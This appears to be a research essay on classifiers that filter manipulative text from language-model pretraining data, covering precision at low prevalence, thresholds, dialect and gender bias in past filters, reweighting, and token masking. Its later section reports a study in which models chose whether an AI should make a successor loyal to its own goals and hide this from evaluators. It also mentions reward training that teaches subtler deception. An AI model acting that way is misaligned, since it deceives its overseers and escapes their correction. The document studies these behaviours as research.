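*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, expresses the same point as a ratio. At a prevalence of 1%, at least half the flags are correct only if recall is at least 99 times the false positive rate. For the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on the ReaMent dialogues, the ratio was less than 4. Ordinary web pages would be easier to classify, but the gap between 4 and 99 is very large.

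Language models that check whether citations are genuine have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of citations are bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, which implies that the model is only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. Some DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the bad citations, but fewer than 3% of their flags are correct.

A precision figure from a test set is a poor guide to precision on the corpus, because target text usually makes up a far larger share of the test set. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect with a program that tried to detect economic announcements from sudden price moves in stock-market futures. They ran it on three lists of candidate dates and checked the results against official calendars. When every date on the list had an announcement, none of the program's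 detections were false. The share of false detections was 9% when 82% of dates had an announcement, and 82% when about 10% did.

The formula predicted 17.7% precision on the third list, and the measured precision was 18.3%. Averaging the precision on the first two lists would have given an estimate of 95.5%.

### Why one average rate misleads

Across all three lists, 59% of the finds were false, but that figure didn't describe any single list. In a web corpus, the false positive rate itself is also likely to vary between kinds of writing. The next table uses assumed rates for illustration, since nobody seems to have measured them for a manipulation filter. The shares of text come from measurements by Wettig and colleagues. For simplicity, the table treats all the text as harmless, which changes little when the target is rare.

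| Format | Share of text | Assumed false positive rate | Loss, as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 40% | 4.6% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Everything else | 41.7% | 3%, but 1% for knowledge articles such as encyclopedia entries | About 1.2% |
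| Total | 100% | | About 8% |

On these assumptions, the filter removes about 8% of harmless text, and over half of that is product pages. The 8% average is accurate for news but wrong for nearly every other kind of text. The breakdown also shows where to improve the filter, since cutting the rate on product pages from 40% to 10% would save about twice as much harmless text as halving the rate for every other kind of text.

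A high false positive rate doesn't always mean low precision. If 5% of product pages and 0.1% of blogs were target text, and the filter caught 90% of the target text in each format, about 11% of the product pages it removed would be target text, compared with 3% of the blogs it removed. The developer needs both the false positive rate and the precision for each format.

A filter may also wrongly remove long documents more often than short ones. ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues ran it on chunks of each document and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A 100,000-word history book would have about 17 chunks. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, it would have an 8% chance of removing the book.

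### Estimating prevalence from the flagged share

All these calculations need the prevalence, which the developer doesn't know. The developer does know what share of the corpus the classifier flagged. If that share is q, rearranging the earlier arithmetic gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

With 5.85% flagged, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimate is 0.85 / 85, or 1%, which is correct. But if the false positive rate is 4.5%, the estimate is 1.6%, and if it is 5.5%, the estimate is 0.4%. The estimate reaches zero when the false positive rate is 5.85% and is negative above that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers make similar comments, sets negative estimates to zero.

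Errors in the recall figure affect the prevalence estimate much less than errors in the false positive rate do. Changing that figure from 80% to 100% lowers the estimate only from 1.1% to 0.9%. The developer would need to test about 7,300 harmless pages to narrow the false positive rate to between 4.5% and 5.5%, and even then the prevalence estimate could vary fourfold.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error for the corrected estimate that accounts for uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. They also show how to divide the labelling between target and harmless examples. In our case, the best split under their variance formula is about 70 harmless pages for every target page.

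The corrected estimate in our example is fragile because the false positive rate is five times the prevalence. The usual warning is that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, because it divides by that number, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking r − f first. In our example r − f is 0.85, well above the 0.09 to 0.67 for the language-model judges in Fiedler's main case study, so a small r − f is not the source of the fragility.

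Fiedler also warns about reusing error rates measured on different material, which in some simulations made the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one. Lee and colleagues show that their method can tolerate a change of material only if the classifier's error rates on target and harmless examples stay the same. A filter that wrongly flags 40% of product pages and 3% of blogs would violate that condition whenever the test set and the corpus had different mixes of formats.

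An early survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 were positive, or 1.5%. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the test had wrongly flagged two of 401 samples known to be negative. The correction then gives a prevalence of about 1.1%, but if the test had flagged six of those samples, the estimate would have been almost zero. Reanalyses cited in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gave ranges of 0% to 2.1% and 0.27% to 3.21%.

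A filter's developer can read some of the flagged pages, which the Santa Clara researchers could not do. In our example, about 15.4% of a random sample of 400 flagged pages would be target text, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying that share by the 5.85% of pages flagged gives 0.9% of the corpus, and dividing by the recall of 90% gives a prevalence of 1%. The range is about 0.8% to 1.2%, much narrower than the Rogan-Gladen range, and this method takes far fewer labels.

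This still requires a figure for recall, so the developer also has to look for target text among the pages the filter kept. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest searches efficiently for rare content. Its system is more likely to sample posts with many views or a high risk score. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the system then weights each label to correct for the uneven sampling, so a post with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much.

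Using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times for the same number of labels. A corpus developer could sample the same way, using token counts in place of views. But relying too heavily on the scores widens the margin of error. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, the margin was 2.9 times as wide at an extreme setting as at a moderate one.

No sampling method corrects mistakes in the labels. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% is wrong in about half of its positive labels, so they tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. For a rare kind of manipulation, disagreement between labellers could easily distort the estimate as much.

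### Showing that a false positive rate is low

To show that a filter wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless pages, a developer has to test at least 3,000 of them. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no flags in 3,000 pages would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Seeing no flags therefore gives an upper bound near 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is about 3/n when none of n pages is flagged, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 pages.

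That is the best case. If the filter flagged three of the 3,000 pages, the upper bound would be about 0.26%. Even a filter with a true rate of 0.05% would flag at least one page in 78% of tests of this size, so planning for a much larger sample would be sensible.

Instead of reading all those pages, the developer can run the filter on a random sample of the corpus and read only the pages it flags, because almost every page in the sample is harmless if the target is rare. With a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag about 30 of 3,000 pages, three of them harmless.

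Measuring recall takes much more reading. With the same filter, about one in 990 unflagged pages would be a missed target page, so finding 100 of them in a random sample would mean reading about 99,000 pages. Score-weighted sampling should reduce this number considerably, but it can't help much with manipulation that the classifier scores as completely ordinary.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold means little without the classifier that produced the scores. For example, O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 for their weapons filter, while Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 for theirs.

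Scores also depend on the mix of examples in the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of target and harmless pages, and a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, that a page from that mix is target text. In a corpus where only 1% of pages are target text, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. A page would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being target text.

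If keeping one target page is as bad as losing k harmless ones, the filter should remove a page when the chance that it is a target page exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if k is 1 and 10% if k is 9. Nobody can measure k, and most developers choose it implicitly by picking a threshold that seems to remove a reasonable amount of text.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which evaluates detectors of AI-generated images, recommends deriving thresholds from the base rate in one's own data. When 1% of images are AI-generated, one of its detectors has a precision of 57%, but a combination of several has a precision of only 13%, because the combination's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

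The same reasoning supports a separate threshold for each format. With the prevalences assumed earlier, a score of 0.9 would mean a 32% chance of target text on a product page but less than 1% on a blog. A single threshold would remove blogs that are much less likely to contain target text, so blogs should have a higher threshold. This assumes the scores are equally informative in both formats, which they may not be.

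Another option is to limit the loss directly, for example by setting each threshold so that the filter removes at most 2% of the harmless text in any format. The total loss would fall from 8% to 2% or less, but recall on product pages would probably fall sharply. No threshold would separate a false "only 3 left" from a true one.

### A cheap first stage and a stronger second one

*Deep Ignorance* used a cheap blocklist to choose which documents a better classifier should read. When a filter removes only pages that both stages flag, the rates multiply:

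recall = r₁ × r₂ and false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

r₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the pages that the first stage sends on. If the first stage has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%, it sends on about 11% of the corpus, and 9% of those pages are target text, compared with 1% of the whole corpus. If the second stage also has a recall of 95% and flags 5% of the harmless pages it receives, the overall recall is 90% and the overall false positive rate is 0.5%.

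The 5% figure is the weak point, because the harmless pages that reach the second stage are the ones that look most like manipulation, such as scam warnings and honest shops that sell aggressively. A model that wrongly flags 1% of random pages might easily flag 30% of these. The overall false positive rate would then be 3%, and precision would fall from 65% to 23%. The developer therefore has to test the second stage on pages that the first has flagged. A stronger reviewer also may not improve the filter, as Chen and colleagues found when they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to theirs.

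*FLUX* (2026), which selects high-quality web text for training, keeps a page if either of two simple classifiers accepts it. This saves good pages that one classifier would have rejected, but it also lets in more poor ones, so *FLUX* raises the first classifier's threshold from about 0.018 to 0.025. A manipulation filter that combined two classifiers this way would also need new thresholds.

The main reason for using two stages is to save computation. A 70-billion-parameter model reading all 550 billion tokens used to train each *Deep Ignorance* model would need about 2.5 times as much computation as the training itself. If it read only the 11% that a first stage sent on, it would need about 27% as much as the training. Training a model ten times as large on the same text would take about ten times as much computation, so the same two-stage filtering would then need less than 3% as much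 as the training.

Running the classifier took less than a third of the computation for O'Brien and colleagues' filter, while using Llama to rewrite papers as extra training examples took about half. A manipulation filter would need a classifier instead of a word list for its first stage, but a small one would still use much less computation than sending everything to a large model.

### Whether false positives matter when text is plentiful

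The 5% filter removes more than five harmless pages for every target page. A developer with trillions of tokens might say this hardly matters because plenty of text remains.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the best support for this reply. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models but keep related knowledge of biology, and they varied the threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of the training text. With enough scale, stricter filtering came closer to the ideal of poor performance on medical text and good performance on everything else. They explain that a strict filter removes nearly all the target text but leaves some of the other text, and a large enough model can still learn from that remainder.

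*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also offers some support. The team chose to accept many false positives in its word-matching filter for discussions of AI, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They replaced the flagged documents with random ones from the remaining text, and the resulting models did about as well on tests of general ability. The team still considers the filter unsuitable for production models. Rathi and Radford also found that stricter filters lowered performance across the board.

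The largest developers also probably have no text to spare. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), they have exhausted the high-quality public text and have to train on it more than once. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that using no filter can be the best choice when computing power is abundant and data is limited. Those results concern quality filters. Removing harmless text can still make a model somewhat worse, though a developer might accept that in exchange for less manipulation.

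The effect of the errors depends mostly on which texts are misclassified. If the errors were random, a 5% false positive rate would leave a random 95% of the harmless text, and the developer could make up the difference by repeating about one page in twenty. Even losing 40% of product pages might be tolerable, since a trillion-token corpus would still contain about 69 billion tokens of them. The remaining pages would be less pushy on average than the full set, but they would still include plenty of ordinary product descriptions.

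A filter can remove most of a small category of text that closely resembles its target without much changing the total share of the corpus it removes. If pages that warn people about controlling partners make up 0.05% of a corpus and the filter removes 80% of them, this adds only 0.04 percentage points to the total, so a developer watching only that figure would not notice. To restore the original amount of such text, the developer would have to use each surviving page five times. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that using encyclopedia text twice worked nearly as well as having twice as much unique text, but heavier repetition was substantially worse. The effect varied between kinds of text, and nobody seems to have measured it for warnings about abuse.

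## What earlier filters removed besides their target

Nobody seems to have published a count of what a manipulation filter removes by mistake. But developers have filtered out obscene, hateful and low-quality pages for years, and several research teams have checked what else those filters removed.

### The C4 blocklist

C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages from April 2019, excludes every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list includes slurs but also "sex", and was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting such words.

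*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

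The team used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity term. The blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of 50, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

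The losses by dialect were larger. A program trained on tweets and census data estimated the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained and less than 1% of those removed.

### Seven filters on the same pages

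In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 pages. They looked for the names of people with a Wikidata entry and sorted these people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
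|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list, as used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, by similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
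| Quality, by similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Each of the five filters aimed at harmful text removed more mentions of a group of women than of any other group. Part of this gap probably comes from the filters removing what they were meant to remove, since pornographic actor was the occupation they removed most often among Western women. The method covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't measure how the filters affected mentions of anyone else.

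The filters often flagged different sentences for removal. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that FastText flagged. All three are meant to detect toxic language, which is easier to define than manipulation. Two manipulation classifiers could easily differ as much, so we would learn little about one by auditing the other.

The quality filters were not a substitute for the harm filters. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of those the harm filters flagged.

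In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students could also describe the harm that keeping or removing a sentence might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that pretraining filters had flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' overall error rate.

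The students wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information and 54 for their political viewpoint. One of the political sentences accused the Democrats of letting in "massive numbers of foreigners" to win votes. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three classifiers meant for screening chatbot conversations did. A manipulation filter that looks for appeals to fear would probably flag it too.

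### Sixteen filters and African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) checked whether newer filters also remove more text in African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect. Across 12 open corpora, the share of documents in the dialect ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2.

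The team then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2 pages, half of them in African American Language and half in what the team calls White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters scored the African American Language pages lower on average, and so were more likely to remove them. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the team found the pages with the same dialect program that Dodge and colleagues had used. Three native speakers checked C4 pages that the program had labelled African American. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those scored above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. A quality filter is supposed to remove such lists, so some of the apparent bias, and some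 of the 42% loss in C4, may be ordinary spam removal.

### How quality filters change the mix

A manipulation filter would normally run on text that a quality filter had already selected. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular quality filters to the 200-billion-token corpus they had sorted by format and kept the 30 billion tokens that scored highest. One filter, from FineWeb-Edu, rates how educational a page is. The other, from DCLM, scores how closely text resembles a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

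| Share of tokens | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

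FineWeb-Edu cut about 23 billion tokens of product pages to 1.2 billion, and DCLM cut the same pages to 0.8 billion. The filters therefore removed about 95% of the text in which "only 3 left" is most likely to appear, although neither was designed to detect manipulation.

A later manipulation filter would therefore have less deceptive text to find. If each format kept the same fraction of deceptive text, the earlier estimate of 0.4–3.5% of the corpus would fall to 0.1–1.3% after FineWeb-Edu and 0.2–2.1% after DCLM. With 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, precision at the low end of the estimate would drop from 42% to about 15% after FineWeb-Edu.

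The filter's mistakes would also fall on different text. With the false positive rates assumed for each format in the previous section, running it after either quality filter would reduce the loss of harmless text from 8% to about 5%. Product pages would account for a quarter to a third of that loss instead of more than half, and most of the rest would come from blogs, comments, essays and news. DCLM's filter raises politics from 7.9% to 12.4% of the text and nearly triples the share of creative writing, so the exemptions for speeches and fiction would matter more. A developer should test the filter and set its thresholds on the text that will reach it.

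Quality filters also favour some authors over others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. When a copy of GPT-3's quality classifier removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents lost 24%. These people write mostly to sell an honest service, and a manipulation filter would then check their remaining pages for sales techniques.

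### Reweighting what remains

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2022 with DALL·E 2, a model that generates images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. A model trained on the remaining images drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo". Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent.

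OpenAI corrected this by making some of the surviving images count for more in training. It trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each image this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and it counts as if it appeared four times. With these weights, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than before filtering, and "man" was 1% more frequent.

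Reweighting also works for text. To even out the losses in C4, a developer could weight each surviving page in African American English about 1.6 times as heavily as one in White-aligned English. *Alignment Pretraining* instead replaced removed pages with random ones from the rest of the corpus, which restores the amount of text but not its original mix.

But the correction has two weaknesses. First, the surviving pages may differ from the lost ones. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist changed the grammar of the African American text that remained. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before the blocklist and far less common after it. Giving the surviving text extra weight would restore the quantity of text but not the feature's frequency. Similarly, if a filter removes most warnings about controlling partners, extra copies of other health pages won't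 replace them.

Reweighting could also undo the filter if the second classifier were very good. The classifier would learn that phishing emails are typical of the unfiltered corpus, and would give the largest weights to the few that the filter had missed. OpenAI used a weak classifier so that it would pick up broad categories and not the filter's rule. For text, a developer could get the same result by basing the weights only on format, topic and dialect.

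Nobody seems to have tried this with a manipulation filter. Wettig and colleagues ran the nearest experiment. They first fixed how much text to take from each topic and format, then used the quality filter to select the best pages within each. This raised average accuracy on general tests from 54.2% to 56.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter. They chose the mix to improve test scores, not to restore the original mix, but the method would work for either purpose.

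OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for particular kinds of image, which left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. The equivalent for text would be to filter for a shorter list of manipulative techniques. This is probably a better first step than reweighting, because it keeps pages that reweighting can't restore once they have been removed.

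### An audit for a manipulation filter

These cases suggest a procedure that a developer could follow before training:

1. **Sample the removed text.** Save a copy of the corpus as it enters the filter, then cluster a random sample of the removed pages by vocabulary and read some from every cluster. Count tokens as well as pages, since the C4 blocklist removed 8% of one and 21% of the other.
2. **Compare shares before and after.** For each format, topic, dialect and period, divide the group's removal rate by the overall rate. If the filter removes 5% of all pages but 300 of 2,000 sampled pages in one dialect, or 15%, that dialect is losing three times as much as average.
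3. **Read the borderline cases.** Take pages that score just above and just below the threshold, and have at least two people answer the questions that Stranisci and colleagues used: whether to remove the page, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it.
4. **Publish the result.** Release the definition, the threshold, the removal rate for each group and the examples that readers disagreed about.

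A random sample won't work for small groups. Pages in African American English make up 0.07% of the corpus, so a random sample of 10,000 pages would include about seven of them. The developer therefore has to search for such pages and then check by hand that the search found the right ones.

Groups also overlap, so a dialect that appears mostly in comment sections may have a high removal rate because of the format. Lucy and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of topic, region and page length. Topic usually mattered more than region, but the language filters still gave pages from Asia the lowest scores after the adjustment.

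Time periods are the hardest to compare because web pages often have no reliable date. Dodge and colleagues used the date when the Internet Archive first saved each address, but the Archive had saved only about 65% of the addresses. This method also dates the page rather than the writing, so a wartime speech posted in 2012 would count as text from 2012.

Developers publish details of their filters less often than they should. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent developers tend to describe their harm filters in general terms and keep the details private. Developers of a manipulation filter have one good reason to withhold the complete set of removed pages, which is that it would be a ready-made training set for a manipulative model. Outsiders could still check the audit's main findings with the removal rates and a small sample of the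 pages.

### Which losses to expect again

A manipulation filter would very likely make the most mistakes on promotional pages, since honest sellers also use urgency and scarcity. It would also remove too many long documents if one flagged passage were enough to discard the whole page. Pages that discuss manipulation without practising it, such as scam warnings and histories of propaganda, would be removed too. C4's filter removed medical and legal pages this way, and Gligorić and colleagues found that much better classifiers made similar mistakes with quoted falsehoods.

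A manipulation filter might remove more text in some dialects than in others, but this is conjecture. The C4 blocklist removed pages for containing particular words, and a manipulation classifier has no such list. The best reason to expect a similar loss is that language models mistook swearing for manipulation in the MentalManip film dialogues, so informal writing in general may be at risk. Earlier filters removed text about women and gay people largely because of sexual vocabulary, which shouldn't matter much to a manipulation filter. It might instead remove personal accounts of controlling relationships, but nobody has measured that either. None of these audits compared removal rates by period or by political side.

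A classifier trained on scam emails might also treat clumsy English as a sign of fraud and remove honest pages by people writing in a second language. A developer should test for this early, because the corpus may already contain very little of their writing. Dodge and colleagues traced a sample of C4's web addresses and found 0.03% as many pages hosted in Nigeria as in the United States, though many Nigerian sites may use servers abroad.

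## What removal does to the model, and the alternatives to deleting documents

No one appears to have published a test of a language model pretrained on a corpus without manipulative or deceptive text. Meta trained Cicero on truthful Diplomacy messages, but those came from a single game. A company could have run such a filter privately, since developers say little about their safety filters, as O'Brien and colleagues note. In a typical example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the things its developer filtered, and leaves detectors for individual harms to later models.

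The best available evidence comes from filters for toxic language, text about AI and medical knowledge, each of which resembles manipulation in some ways.

### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora. To study toxicity, they scored every document with the Perspective classifier and removed those above a chosen threshold. They then measured how much toxic text each model wrote, and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table shows the results for C4, relative to a model trained on all of it.

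| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic text | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Most of that loss was on the hardest tests. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of examples meant to fool classifiers, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. Fine-tuning on examples from the same collections didn't reverse the loss.

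Some of the damage may come from losing 39% of the corpus, regardless of what the removed text contained. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained each version twice.

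As expected, a model trained on data containing 10% 4chan text wrote more toxic text than a model trained without any. But after attempts to correct it, it became less toxic than the clean model. The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen prompts.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
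| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues found that models trained on some 4chan text represented toxicity more distinctly, which probably makes toxicity easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

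The 4chan model's advantage is real, but the top-line numbers exaggerate it because strong steering also made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one, since the two harmed prediction about equally. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

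Manipulation is partly a style, and these results probably apply to that part of it. A model trained on fewer guilt trips and false deadlines should produce fewer of them unprompted, but it may also be worse at recognizing them. Being worse at recognizing them would be a serious problem in a chatbot that people ask whether a message from their bank is genuine.

Rathi and Radford give a reason to expect the loss. After filtering out medical text, they trained the models to refuse medical questions. Models whose pretraining data had individual medical tokens removed learned this easily. They refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. Rathi and Radford think such a model only has to detect words that were rare in its pretraining data. Toxicity is different because the words are still common in the filtered data and only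 their toxic use is missing. The same is true of manipulation, which uses common words such as "account", "Friday" and "password".

The argument for keeping bad examples also depends on developers being able to correct the model later, which is less certain for manipulation than for swearing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most methods of training models not to manipulate have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations. For example, developers who reward true statements can inadvertently teach a model subtler deception.

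Manipulation is also a skill, and neither toxicity experiment tested whether filtering removes a skill. The weapons filters are better evidence on that question, but only for manuals and other specialised knowledge.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether training on text about AI systems behaving badly makes a model behave worse. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about villains such as HAL 9000. For two others, they kept everything and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

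The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The first group of questions came from articles, and the added documents described situations like those in the questions. The second group came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for it.

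| Training data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped far more and didn't require deleting anything. Doing both was about as good as adding the examples alone. The benefit persisted after later tuning. With a standard prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the tuned model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the tuned unfiltered model. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. The drawback was a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on general tests.

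The good examples often described an AI that considered deceiving someone and decided against it. A filter that removed every depiction of deception would remove these documents too. The content of the examples also mattered, since classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion helped much less.

A personality test in the appendix is even more relevant to manipulation because it includes questions about Machiavellianism, the tendency to use other people for one's own ends. The filtered model scored higher on such traits than the unfiltered one, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and its answers were closer to random. Adding good examples lowered the Machiavellianism score.

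These results apply well to whether a chatbot will choose to deceive its user, but they don't show whether it could do so skilfully, because the models only picked between written options. The team also filtered text about AI, not scams and sales pitches by people, and couldn't repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance. Still, a developer who wants an honest chatbot has better evidence for adding examples of honesty than for deleting examples of manipulation.

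### Masking part of a page

A filter can remove a few words instead of a whole document. Rathi and Radford tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

Experiments on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters compared masking or replacing individual tokens with deleting whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, masking tokens did less damage to related knowledge of biology than deleting documents did. In the largest models, replacing tokens lowered performance on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Deleting documents lowered it only to the level of one trained with about 1/30.

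A false alarm removes much less training text when the filter masks the flagged passage instead of deleting the whole document. If a classifier mistakes the phishing email in a thriller for a real one, the model can still learn from the rest of the novel. Similarly, a travel diary with one line of flattery loses only that line.

Label errors still matter. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Token classifiers were less affected by poor labels than document classifiers were. A large token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels was better than the weaker one, while a large document classifier trained the same way was worse. Labelling whole sentences or documents worked nearly as well as labelling individual tokens, so a developer could ask people to mark manipulative sentences.

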